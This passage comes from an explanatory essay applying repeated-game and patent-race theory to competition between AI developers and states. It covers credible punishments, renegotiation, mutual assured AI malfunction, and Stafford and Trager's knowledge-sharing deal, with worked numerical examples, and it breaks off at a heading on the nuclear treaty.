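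Subgame-perfect equilibrium seems to predict very little about a race with no known end, because it allows mutual restraint, mutual racing and almost everything in between. Rasmusen concludes that, in an infinitely repeated game, "claiming that particular behavior arises in a perfect equilibrium is meaningless." *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) quotes Jean Tirole, who called the number of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches", and a 1993 article in which Fudenberg and Maskin themselves describe the theory as "somewhat disappointing". In the AI debate, one adviser can say that racing is an equilibrium and another that restraint is, and both can be right about the same model.

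Requiring threats to be credible does little to narrow the range of equilibrium payoffs. *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1990) gives conditions under which the Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria of a repeated game have the same payoffs once players are patient enough. Subgame perfection rules out the empty embargo threat in a one-year game, but over many years patient players can usually find a credible punishment that supports the same result.

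Whether doubts about a rival's rationality lead to restraint depends on the kind of irrationality suspected. In the model of Kreps and colleagues, a small chance that a player is committed to tit-for-tat leads to restraint in a long finite race. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) show that other kinds of irrationality, however unlikely, lead to other outcomes. By varying the kind, they obtain any average payoffs that patient players could sustain in an infinitely repeated game. A modeller who predicts restraint on these grounds must therefore explain why developers suspect each other of playing tit-for-tat and not, for example, of being determined to race.

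A first reply to the objection is that the theory does exclude some outcomes. In the running example, it rules out permanent mutual restraint when δ is below 0.5 and, if AGI is 30 per cent likely to arrive each year, when the prize is above about 16. A richer model can narrow the range further. In a model with a shared hazard, Fudenberg and Koh find conditions under which perpetual racing is the only subgame-perfect outcome, and they bound the probability of disaster across all subgame-perfect equilibria.

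The thresholds also help predict behaviour. Dal Bó and Fréchette combine data from 15 laboratory studies of the prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 participants. By their seventh repeated game, 14 per cent of participants cooperated in the first round when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, compared with 49 per cent when it could. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but about half the participants still defected in the first round when they could have sustained cooperation, so it is a mistake to assume that players will reach the best available equilibrium.

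One explanation is that restraint is risky when a developer is unsure of its rival's strategy. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to follow the grim trigger and to race every year. In the running example, A should then follow the grim trigger only if δ is at least 0.6. Game theorists call restraint risk dominant above this threshold. Dal Bó and Fréchette measure the gain from racing alone, g, and the loss from restraining alone, ℓ, both divided by the gain from mutual restraint over mutual racing. The threshold for equilibrium is g/(1+g), and the threshold for risk dominance is (g+ℓ)/(1+g+ℓ). Here g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.6. The equilibrium threshold does not depend on ℓ because nobody restrains alone in equilibrium.

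Applying the stricter test to the race with an unknown end reduces the largest prize compatible with restraint:

| Chance that the race ends in a given year | Largest prize if restraint must be an equilibrium | Largest prize if restraint must also be risk dominant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 245 | 110 |
| 20% | 54 | 21 |
| 30% | 16 | 4 |
| 40% | 4 | None |

When the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending and the prize is 40, restraint is an equilibrium, but a developer should begin with restraint only if it is at least 79 per cent sure that its rival will do the same. In the laboratory data, 56 per cent of participants cooperated where cooperation was risk dominant and 16 per cent where it was not. This gap is somewhat wider than the one between games that met the equilibrium condition and games that did not, though cooperation still varied widely among games where it was risk dominant.

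Economists have proposed other ways to choose among the equilibria. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, use a set of axioms to derive a single criterion, which also requires more patience than the standard threshold. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, lets the players talk before they choose their strategies and obtains a different critical discount factor, which helped predict cooperation in laboratory experiments. For AI developers, the prediction then depends on whether they can talk before the race, even if nothing they say is binding.

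## Which punishments a rival would carry out

The grim trigger deters a breach in the running example whenever δ is at least 0.5, but it also turns a single mistake into permanent racing. Developers could threaten a milder punishment, a harsher one, or one other than racing, but any of these threats works only if the punisher would still want to carry it out after the breach.

### Racing for a few years

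Suppose both developers race for k years after any breach and then go back to restraint. A developer that breaches gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each of the next k years, so restraint holds if

δ + δ² + … + δᵏ ≥ 1

One year of racing is never enough to deter, because a loss of 2 next year always counts for less than a gain of 2 now. Two years are enough if δ is at least about 0.62, and three if it is at least about 0.54. Racing forever lowers the threshold only to 0.5, so a three-year punishment deters almost as well as a permanent one.

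A short punishment also makes accidents less harmful. At δ = 0.9, two years of racing lowers each developer's payoff by 3.8, compared with 20 if they race for ever. A deliberate breach still yields less than restraint, about 28.6 compared with 30.

A longer punishment is needed to deter a breach when the race ends with a prize. In the race with a 20 per cent chance of ending each year, the prize is 40, and a developer that races alone in the final year has a 90 per cent chance of winning it. A breach gains a developer 5.2 immediately. It takes seven years of mutual racing to outweigh that gain, although the race lasts only five years on average.

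Both developers would carry out these punishments, because mutual racing is an equilibrium of the stage game. Holding back during the punishment would earn a developer 0 instead of 1 and would not end the punishment sooner.

### The harshest credible punishment

A modeller who wants to know whether any credible threat could sustain restraint can start with the worst credible threat. *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) proved that when players discount the future, each has a worst subgame-perfect equilibrium. Abreu's "optimal penal code" threatens each player with that player's worst equilibrium. It can support any course of play that a subgame-perfect equilibrium without randomization can support.

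For two developers, the resulting plan has only three paths, even though there are infinitely many possible histories. One is the path they intend to follow, and the other two are punishments, one for each developer. Every breach by a given developer, large or small, triggers the same punishment. If a developer does not go along with its punishment, the punishment starts again.

In the running example, permanent mutual racing is the harshest possible punishment, because it holds each developer to its minimax payoff of 1 a year. No threat of future racing can therefore sustain permanent mutual restraint between developers whose δ is below the threshold of 0.5.

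In the contest for a prize of 100, suppose the developers agree to spend 10 each, which earns them 40 each. The threat to go back to spending 25 for ever sustains the agreement when δ is at least about 0.31. A harsher but shorter punishment works at lower values of δ. After a breach, both spend 45 for a single year, earn 5 each, and then return to 10. If either spends less than 45 during that year, they repeat it. Breaking the agreement gains a developer at most 6.8 now and loses it 35 next year. Underspending in the punishment year gains at most 5.8 and also loses 35 the year after. Neither is worthwhile if δ is at least about 0.19. Economists call this a stick and carrot punishment. Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) show that when players can also pay one another, punishments of this form are enough to support every equilibrium payoff, even if the players observe each other's actions imperfectly.

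A different punishment also works in chicken, where the grim trigger failed because, at m = 1.5, neither developer would keep racing while the other raced. The breacher could hold back for one year while the other developer races, which is an equilibrium of the stage game. The breach raised the breacher's payoff by 0.5 and the punishment lowers it by 4.5, so a δ of about 0.11 is enough to deter the breach.

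### The temptation to forgive

Subgame perfection requires that no player would back out of a punishment alone, but the players might still agree to back out together. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that this possibility weakens any punishment that hurts both sides. Once a breach has set off the grim trigger at δ = 0.9, each developer can expect 10 from racing forever or 30 from returning to restraint together, so both would gain 20 by calling off the punishment. A developer that expects forgiveness can race once and then propose a return to restraint, which is worth 5 + 27 = 32, more than the 30 from continued restraint.

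Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its phases is worse for both players than another. Grim trigger fails this test because both developers prefer the restraint phase to the punishment phase. Always racing passes because it has only one phase.

Restraint can also be subgame-perfect if the punisher profits from the punishment. After A's breach, A holds back for some years while B races, and then both restrain. B earns 5 a year instead of 3 during the punishment, so it has no reason to end it early. A must also be willing to accept the punishment. If it lasts two years and A races in the first, A gains 1 that year, but the punishment restarts and mutual restraint resumes a year later, so A loses 3 two years from now. A therefore accepts the punishment only if 3δ² ≥ 1, or δ is at least about 0.58. At that δ, the threat is also more than enough to deter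 the original breach.

| Length of punishment | Lowest δ if both race | Lowest δ if the breacher holds back while the other races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Never works | 0.67 |
| 2 years | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 3 years | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 4 years | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| For ever | 0.50 | Never works |

More elaborate punishments close the remaining gap. *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) reports van Damme's result that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is renegotiation-proof at exactly the discount factors at which it is subgame-perfect. In the running example at δ = 0.5, A's punishment can be to hold back for two years while B races, then race alone for a year, after which both restrain. At its start, this punishment is worth 2 to A, the same as racing for ever.

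The prisoner's dilemma is unusually favourable in this respect. Farrell and Maskin calculate that when two firms compete on price, an agreement to share the monopoly profit is renegotiation-proof only if each firm gets at least almost a third of it. In *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”* (2019), Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon found a mistake in the proof of the general theorem and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. The thresholds in the table were calculated directly and do not depend on the theorem. Farrell and Maskin also doubt that their definition of renegotiation-proofness suits games with three or more players, because a smaller group could make its own deal.

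Other economists argue that players would not forgive so easily. Farrell and Maskin describe a proposal by de Marzo in which the original agreement remains a social norm and any player can insist on returning to it. In Asheim's version, a player that seems to accept an offer of forgiveness can cheat and then invoke the norm, so nobody trusts the offer. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* models the negotiation itself, and a proposal to forgive can fail there because rejecting it leads to an outcome that rewards the player who refused and harms the one who proposed it.

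The prize is the larger difficulty for AI developers. A country that has broken an agreement might accept a year of holding back if it could resume on equal terms, but the race might end during that year. With the prize of 40 and the 20 per cent chance of an end, a one-year punishment of this kind is too mild to deter a breach. The breacher would refuse a two-year punishment, since it gains 4.2 at once by racing and loses about 3.6 from the delay. Seven years of mutual racing would deter a breach, but both countries would be tempted to call it off.

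### Sabotage as a best response

Renewed racing works slowly because it only takes away future gains. A punishment that stops the breacher before it profits can work without patient players or many remaining years, as in the embargo game, provided the punisher would carry it out. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose such a deterrent between states, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They expect states to do this because a rival's superintelligence threatens their survival whether the rival uses it to dominate them or loses control of it.

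Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the analogy between MAIM and nuclear mutual assured destruction fails. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that nuclear deterrence relies on threatening retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on threatening to stop a project before it becomes dangerous. MAIM can therefore work even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

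Suppose A is racing and B has to decide whether to sabotage its project. Compared with doing nothing, sabotage pays B if

(cut in the chance that A dominates × harm to B) > cost of sabotage + (chance of retaliation × harm of retaliation)

Suppose A has a 30 per cent chance of achieving dominance, and B would lose 100 if A succeeded. Sabotage would halve that chance, reducing B's expected loss by 15. B would lose 3 by carrying out the sabotage and would face a 20 per cent chance of retaliation, in which it would lose another 40, so its expected loss from sabotage is 3 + 8 = 11. B therefore gains 4 on average by sabotaging A. If the chance of retaliation were above 30 per cent, B would do nothing.

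B may also have the option of racing to catch up, instead of sabotaging A or doing nothing. If B could halve A's chance by spending 5 on this race, it would gain 10, and sabotage would no longer be its best response. Delaney similarly argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China may not attack an American project if it believes it can follow closely behind.

The threat also has to deter A. Suppose A values dominance at 100 and restraint at 0, and loses 5 by racing. Without sabotage, A has a 30 per cent chance of success, so racing is worth 30 − 5 = 25. Sabotage cuts that chance to 15 per cent, but racing is still worth 15 − 5 = 10, before counting losses from any conflict that follows. A therefore races even though it believes the threat, and its rival carries out the sabotage. To deter A only by lowering its chance of success, sabotage would have to cut that chance to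 below 5 per cent.

B's estimate of retaliation depends on what A would want to do after an attack, so a modeller works backwards from A's last move. Delaney divides the argument into three claims, with the United States leading and China threatening. The first is that China expects a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, which he thinks is about 70 per cent likely. Given that, he thinks China has a 60 per cent chance of delaying American AI by at least six months through sabotage. Given both, he thinks the United States is 60 per cent likely to back down rather than risk a world war. The probability that all three hold is therefore about 25 per cent. The last claim affects the earlier ones, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, and the United States may not race openly if it expects to back down.

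### Is the threat credible?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, published an early critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their objection that halting a programme leaves a state essentially as badly off as losing it to an attack. If so, the state may as well continue and hope that the attack fails or never comes. A reasons this way in the example.

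In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr also says the threat "just isn't credible". He doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of targets involved without nuclear weapons, or that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war. In terms of the condition above, sabotage removes little of the danger, B cannot estimate the danger well, and the expected losses from retaliation are enormous. A rival that reached superintelligence first could also block the attack.

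Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances and unevenly across fields, so that there would be no single moment when a rival had to decide. A threat that is credible against one large step may not be credible against many small ones. Suppose A's 30 per cent chance of dominance builds up in 30 steps of one percentage point. If sabotage can undo only the latest step, it prevents a loss of 1 for B but causes B a loss of 11. B would never act, although it would lose 30 over the whole sequence. Delaney calls this strategy of taking small steps salami-slicing.

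*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests MAIM against established conditions for deterrence. The deterring state must communicate a clear red line, commit credibly to a response, and make that response severe enough. The paper concludes that MAIM in its current form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja have answers to most of this. Their proposed red line is a fleet of AI systems designing the next generation fully autonomously. They write that in most projections rivals would have months to years between that point and superintelligence. They also write that a red line need not be precise. In the salami example, A gains 1 from each step. If A would lose 25 from sabotage, it stops as soon as it thinks the chance of sabotage at each step is above 4 per cent. But A must have some reason to believe that B would act even that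 often.

Their proposal also includes escalation ladders, in which states begin with minor disruption and leave room for negotiation. A first measure that removed a tenth of the danger would be worth 3 to B. If B expected to lose 2 by taking it, including the risk of retaliation, B would take it even if it would never carry out a full-scale attack. The measure would not stop A, but it would show A that B was willing to act. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM is useful even against a state determined to race, because that state must divert resources from research to protect its project, and doing so reveals its intentions.

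More broadly, they reply that the RAND critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence creates. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would push states towards early attacks whether or not anyone had proposed a doctrine. This is a fair point about how a race under MAIM compares with one without it, but it does not make the threat of sabotage more credible. It better supports the claim that states will be tempted to sabotage one another than the claim that the threat will keep them from racing.

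Repetition could support a threat that would not be credible in a single round. B might sabotage A at a loss this year if it would otherwise face a larger loss later. A review of van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) explains the weakness of such arrangements. In the usual proofs, punishing is rational only because the original offender would punish the punisher for not doing so. Here, A would have to punish B for not sabotaging A.

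Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against protecting their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, since rivals can still threaten projects that remain exposed. Mazarr recommends the opposite. Gradual protection is dangerous, however, because it gives B a reason to sabotage early. If B expects sabotage to remove half of the danger today but only a fifth next year, the saving will fall from 15 to 6, below the cost of 11, so B must act now or give up the option.

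Resilience against the rival's AI is a safer way to change the incentives. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States strengthen its own AI ecosystem and its defences against an adversary's AI-enabled military power, rather than try to win the race or slow it. If such measures halved the harm to B from A's dominance, sabotage would save B only 7.5 in the example, and B would no longer want to attack. Mazarr's plan combines resilience with formal American and Chinese commitments not to pre-empt each other's progress. Such a commitment is credible because the state making it would gain nothing by attacking, which is also why a threat of sabotage is not credible.

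### Root's models of sabotage and shared risk

In his RAND paper, Root first finds mutual sabotage in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. He then adds breakthroughs that produce "wonder weapons", repeated play, and pre-emptive strikes to the model. Each addition strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the situation less stable.

The running example shows why a wonder weapon would have this effect. If racing alone yields 15 instead of 5, and being left behind yields −10 instead of 0, the lowest δ at which the grim trigger sustains restraint rises from 0.5 to about 0.86. Root's result for repeated play is more surprising, because Abraham and colleagues, also at RAND, find that repetition can make restraint possible in games where a single round does not. The two results are compatible because repetition only adds equilibria, and some of the added ones are worse than the single-round outcome.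 A weapon that settles the contest also leaves no later rounds in which to punish its owner.

A state may also strike pre-emptively because it fears an attack. Suppose each state gets 3 if neither strikes, −2 if it strikes, and −10 if it waits and the other strikes. A state should then strike if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above about 38 per cent. If being attacked gives −30 instead of −10, the threshold falls to about 15 per cent. Neither state wants war, and peace is an equilibrium, but a misread signal could start a war. Mazarr warns of such a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

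Cooperation returns in Root's last model, which includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. He finds that these could create the conditions for cooperation to support non-proliferation. The running example with the wonder weapon gives a sense of how large the shared risk would have to be. If each racer adds an expected loss of m to both sides' payoffs, a breach gains 12 − m in the first year, while mutual racing costs each side 2 + 2m in every later year. The threshold for restraint becomes

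δ ≥ (12 − m)/(14 + m)

At m = 4, the minimum discount factor for mutual restraint is about 0.44, so two states with δ = 0.6 that could not sustain restraint before now can. The risk reduces the gain from a breach and makes the retaliation worse for both sides. Above m = 12, a state does not benefit from racing alone even for a single year.

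## Leads that carry over, and deals that share technology

In a repeated game, developers face the same payoffs every year, whatever they did the year before. Real developers keep what they have learned. A company that races for a year starts the next one with better models, so its rival faces a different decision. In the two-year race, a one-step lead changed the final year. Economists began studying longer races of this kind in the 1980s, in work on patents.

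### What each position is worth

The state of a race is the set of facts from the past that affect future payoffs. In Gan's model of a pause, the state includes the leader's and the follower's capabilities and what each knows about safety. Gan measures the leader's advantage both as the time since the leader was where the follower is now and as the number of months the leader could stop completely and still be ahead.

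To add a lead to the running example, suppose that a developer that races alone from a level start starts the next year one step ahead, and that a developer earns an extra 0.5 in every year it starts ahead. The trailing developer draws level by racing alone. If both make the same choice, the gap stays the same. The lead never exceeds one step.

The grim trigger now deters less, because a developer that breaks the agreement keeps its lead while both race. With δ = 0.9, a breach yields 5 now and 1.5 in every later year, a discounted total of 18.5, compared with 30 for restraint. The lowest δ at which restraint holds rises from 0.5 to about 0.57. If the lead added 2 a year to the developer's racing payoff instead of 0.5, restraint would not hold at any δ below 1.

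A modeller can find the value of each state by starting with a guess for every state, such as zero. The modeller then treats each state as a single year, adds the discounted guesses as future payoffs, and solves for an equilibrium, whose payoffs become the new guesses. In the example, both developers race in the first round of this calculation, which gives values of 1 for a developer that is level, 1.5 for one that is ahead and 1 for one that is behind. The second round gives 1.9, 2.85 and 1.9. The values approach 10, 15 and 10, and after 44 rounds they are within 1 per cent of those figures. Each round adds a year to the race, so the method is backward induction continued until the initial guesses no longer matter.

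The result is a Markov perfect equilibrium, a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which choices depend only on the current state, not on how it came about. In the original running example, the state never changes, so choices under a Markov strategy cannot depend on past play, and racing every year is the only Markov perfect equilibrium. The grim trigger is not a Markov strategy, because it can prescribe restraint after one history and racing after another in the same state.

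Once a lead carries over, developers can detect a breach from the state, meaning who is ahead. Suppose both developers restrain when they are level, and when one is ahead, it holds back while the other races and catches up. At δ = 0.9, being level is then worth 30, being ahead 27.5 and being behind 32. Racing alone from a level start is worth 5 + 0.9 × 27.5 = 29.75, slightly less than restraint. A developer that is ahead gets 27.5 by giving up its lead and 26.25 by racing again before giving it up. Neither developer gains from a single departure in any state, so these strategies also form a Markov perfect equilibrium. The equilibrium fails if the lead is worth more than about 0.8 a year.

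A calculation that starts from zero never reaches this second equilibrium, but one that starts from 30, 27.5 and 32 can stay at it. Finding one Markov perfect equilibrium therefore does not show that it is the only one.

### When the laggard gives up

Vickers's doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), begins with a race between runners who find running painful, and more so the faster they go. A runner who starts well behind may decide that trying is futile, and the leader can then jog to the finish. The runner behind gives up because they believe the leader would stay ahead however hard they reasonably tried, so the argument depends on which threats are credible.

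In the first model of *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), a firm's chance of discovery at any moment depends on how long it has been doing research. One of two firms starts slightly earlier. Research would be profitable for one firm alone, but both would lose money if both continued to the end. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the later firm drops out at once, however short the head start.

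If both firms continued, the early firm would be the first to gain enough experience to break even against an active rival. From then on it would never quit, so the later firm would have to. Both can work this out from the beginning, so the later firm gains nothing by staying until that point. It gives up even though discovery is a matter of luck and its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

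Another of their models has a simple numerical solution. Two firms need a certain number of steps to win a patent worth, say, 100. Each period, a firm can stand still, take one step at a cost of 5, or take two steps at a cost of 15. It learns only afterwards what its rival did. If both finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and a tie gives each an even chance. Backward induction from the finish gives these results:

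| Steps left (A, B) | What A does | What B does | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Two steps | Two steps | 35 | 35 |
| 1, 2 | Two steps with chance 70% | Gives up with chance 80% | 85 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | One step | Gives up | 95 | 0 |
| 2, 2 | Two steps | Two steps | 35 | 35 |
| 2, 3 | Two steps with chance 57% | Gives up with chance 92% | 85 | 0 |
| 3, 3 | Two steps | Two steps | 20 | 20 |

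Firms that are level sprint. A firm that is one step behind usually gives up, and one that is two steps behind always does, so the leader can finish at the cheaper pace. A larger prize does not bring back a firm that is two steps behind, but if the firms are level, doubling the prize to 200 makes them sprint from as early as 12 steps before the finish instead of 6.

In this model the follower can catch up only because the leader doesn't see its effort in time. If the firms observed each other twice as often, only a follower within half a step of the leader would still compete. Observing a rival more often therefore makes a small lead more decisive.

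Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, let firms move in turn and spend as much as they like each time. They find that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that any effect of competition on the winner occurs only in the first stage of the race. Vickers explains the result with "safety zones", the combinations of distances from the finish at which one firm is certain to win and the other spends nothing. "Trigger zones" lie between the two firms' safety zones, and there the firm that moves first jumps into its own safety zone.

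A firm can be ahead in this sense while farther from the finish, because being ahead also depends on how much each firm values the prize, how efficient its research is and how heavily it discounts the future. Suppose progress grows with the square root of spending, and two firms discount equally and take turns very quickly. A firm that values the prize four times as much as its rival can then win from almost twice as far away.

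For AI, these results suggest that a developer with a clear lead could slow down without losing much. Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a significant lead applies to this situation. But the result depends on the laggard earning nothing unless it wins. An AI developer in second place still sells its models, so it has a reason to continue even if it expects to lose.

Luck can also keep a laggard in the race. Fudenberg and colleagues divide research into two stages, a preliminary invention and then the patentable design. The laggard may make the preliminary invention first, and its rival may then drop out. Depending on the costs and chances, the laggard gives up at once, stays for a limited time, or stays until the other firm completes the first stage early.

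Vickers models a race with several stages in which a firm's effort sets its chance per unit of time of completing the next stage, at a cost of half the effort squared. In equilibrium, a firm's effort equals the increase in value it would get from completing the stage. If the prize is worth 1 and both firms have one stage left, each makes an effort of 2/3 and the race is worth 1/3 to each.

| Stages left (leader, laggard) | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Leader's chance of winning |
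|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 1, 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 1, 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 94% |

The laggard never gives up completely, but the race slows as the gap widens. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) prove the same pattern for a race in which only the gap matters, and show that under certain conditions it extends to a race in which each firm's distance from the finish matters. *Racing Under Uncertainty*, a later version with continuous time and players who may be unequal, finds that the laggard is similarly discouraged in some cases.

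People did not follow this theory closely in a laboratory test of the 1987 model (Zizzo 2002, *Racing with uncertainty*). Level players invested more near the end of the race, as the theory predicts. But leaders did not invest more than followers who were not far behind, and the race did not approach a monopoly as the gap widened. If AI developers behave like these players, a lead would reduce competition less than the theory suggests.

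### A race with accidents and shared knowledge

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary public draft, models two states seeking transformative AI (TAI), a breakthrough that would change the strategic position of both. It adds three features that matter for AI: players benefit from progress along the way, accidents hurt both sides, and the leader can give knowledge to the laggard. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes and helps countries run them safely.

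Each period, which can be thought of as a year, has four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research makes a discovery with probability 0.4 and, independently, may cause a failure, such as an accident that spills across borders. In the example below, each researching state adds an expected loss of 0.25 to both sides' payoffs.
3. Both learn whether anyone has reached TAI. Neither knows in advance how much knowledge it takes. Each discovery that goes beyond what the leader already had has a 10 per cent chance of being enough.
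4. The state with more knowledge decides how much of it to share. Shared knowledge causes no new failures, because the leader has already tested it.

In the paper's main example, each discovery adds one unit to a state's stock of knowledge. A unit that only the leader has earns it 0.9 a year, while a unit that both states have earns each of them 0.45. The first state to reach TAI gains 1 a year forever, and the other loses 4 a year. The discount factor is 0.95. Only the gap in knowledge between the two states affects their choices.

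Without an agreement, the outcome depends on whether a laggard with no hope of winning would still do research. A unit that yields 0.45 a year from next year onwards is worth 0.45 × 19 = 8.55. A year of research brings the laggard one such unit with probability 0.4, so the expected gain is 3.42, which exceeds the cost of 1.25, including the laggard's own failures. The laggard therefore continues however far behind it falls, and both states do research until one reaches TAI. Stafford and Trager call this a perpetual race.

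If a unit of knowledge were worth less than about 0.33 a year to the leader, instead of 0.9, a laggard that fell too far behind would no longer find research worthwhile and would drop out for good. The race would then be a limited one.

### The sharing deal

In Stafford and Trager's proposed deal, the laggard does no research, and the leader shares one unit of older knowledge after each discovery, except a discovery that brings TAI. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does research, both return to racing permanently, as in a grim trigger strategy, but in a race where the state changes.

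Under the deal, the leader is certain to reach TAI first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both also suffer half as many failures, since only one of them is experimenting. Because the leader shares one unit for each discovery, the gap stays constant, and the two states face the same decision each year.

To check the deal, a modeller first computes the value of the race at each gap, then compares each side's alternatives. The laggard's alternative to the deal is racing. The leader is most tempted to break the deal just after a discovery, when it can keep a unit to itself for a gain of 8.55 and set off a race. All values in the table exclude what the states already earn from their initial knowledge.

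| Gap | Laggard's value under the deal | Laggard's value in a race | Leader's gain from keeping a discovery | Leader's loss from the race that follows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 8.6 | 11.7 | Laggard breaks the deal |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 8.6 | 9.3 | Deal holds |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 8.6 | 8.1 | Leader breaks the deal |
| 4 | −2.4 | −10.2 | 8.6 | 7.3 | Leader breaks the deal |

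A laggard one unit behind rejects the deal because its chance of winning is too good to give up. At a gap of 2, it prefers the deal, even though the deal has a negative value because the laggard expects to lose the race to TAI. At a gap of 3 or more, the laggard would be even more willing, but it poses too little threat to the leader for the leader to agree.

The punishment hurts both sides, so the states might want to forgive a breach and renew the deal. But if the leader withholds a discovery when the gap is 2, the gap grows to 3, where the leader would break the renewed deal too. The renewed deal could last only if the leader first handed over the discovery it had withheld.

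Stafford and Trager prove that a large enough lead prevents a race only when the yearly benefit of each discovery is below a certain threshold. They call this the "Hopeless Laggard" effect. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold is a yearly benefit of 0.5 for each unit that only the leader has. Below about 0.33, a distant laggard gives up even if the leader shares nothing. Between 0.33 and 0.5, it would continue research on its own, but the leader prefers to share in order to avoid the laggard's accidents.

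When the benefit is 0.9, as in the example, the leader gives up too much by sharing with a laggard that poses no threat. An agreement is then possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the "Goldilocks" effect. They find it when discoveries are frequent, each is unlikely to bring TAI, each has a mid-range benefit, and the stakes of TAI are high. If the benefit is too high, no gap allows an agreement.

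High stakes help sustain the deal because they give the leader more to lose from a race. In a second example, the loser of the race to TAI loses only 1 a year instead of 4. The laggard would accept the deal however far behind it was. But the leader has less to lose from a race, so it would rather keep its discoveries even if it is just one unit ahead, and the deal never holds.

Solving the model for other losses shows how narrow the conditions are:

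| Gap | Yearly loss from coming second at which the deal holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| 2 | 3.0 to 5.8 |
| 3 | 5.1 to 12.4 |

With a loss of 2.5, the deal fails at every gap, because the laggard breaks it at a gap of 1 and the leader breaks it at 2 or more. This is partly because knowledge is measured in whole units. Stafford and Trager suspect that, if knowledge were continuous, a laggard very close behind might always refuse the deal.

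The deal restrains only the laggard. The leader continues research at full speed, so TAI arrives after about 25 years on average in the example, much as it would in a race with a clear leader. In this model, TAI brings a prize to the winner and a loss to the loser but no danger that both sides share, and accidents come only from earlier discoveries. The deal therefore reduces accidents before TAI without making TAI safer. Reducing the risk of losing control of superintelligence would require an agreement that also slows the leader. Stafford and Trager accept that a complete ban might be better for humanity in some areas of research.

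Sharing also keeps the laggard close. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a companion draft on when states deploy technology before making it safe, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that when rivals are highly adversarial, a laggard that is not far behind may use risky technology to gamble for an advantage. If the states are only moderately hostile, the laggard uses it only if it has caught up.

The leader also has to be able to withhold its discoveries. In Gan's model, some of the leader's knowledge reaches the follower even without an agreement, until the follower overtakes the leader. The more knowledge leaks this way, the less the leader can offer in return for restraint and the weaker its threat to stop sharing. Gan also examines an agreement that commits the follower to the leader's safety research, which would share safety knowledge without necessarily sharing capability.

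In the main example, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager find that some deals still hold even if one side can hide its research or its discoveries.

### Why payments can unravel

Instead of sharing technology, the leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race. Stafford and Trager find that such a deal sometimes works, including in some cases where sharing does not. Unlike sharing, though, it widens the gap with each discovery, because the laggard stops learning while the leader continues.

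Suppose a laggard would drop out without being paid at a gap of 5. The leader then has no reason to keep paying at that gap. At a gap of 4, the laggard knows that the next discovery will end the payments, so it may do better to start racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and has no reason to pay at 4 either. The same argument applies at 3 and at each smaller gap, so the deal fails at the start. Deals unravel the same way in a race with a known final year, with the date in place of the gap.

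The argument is strongest when discoveries come quickly. If the probability of a discovery is 0.4 a year, the next one is on average two and a half years away. If it is 0.02, the next one is on average 50 years away, and a laggard whose payments end with that discovery may be willing to accept them for that long. Stafford and Trager therefore find that sharing technology succeeds where payments fail when basic discoveries are frequent but TAI is still far off.

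A single large payment at the beginning does not keep the laggard from doing research once it has the money, unless an outside authority enforces the contract. Under the sharing deal, the laggard receives its reward in instalments. The leader's promise to keep sharing is credible because the laggard can go back to racing from the same distance behind at any time.

### Does the nuclear treaty fit the model?

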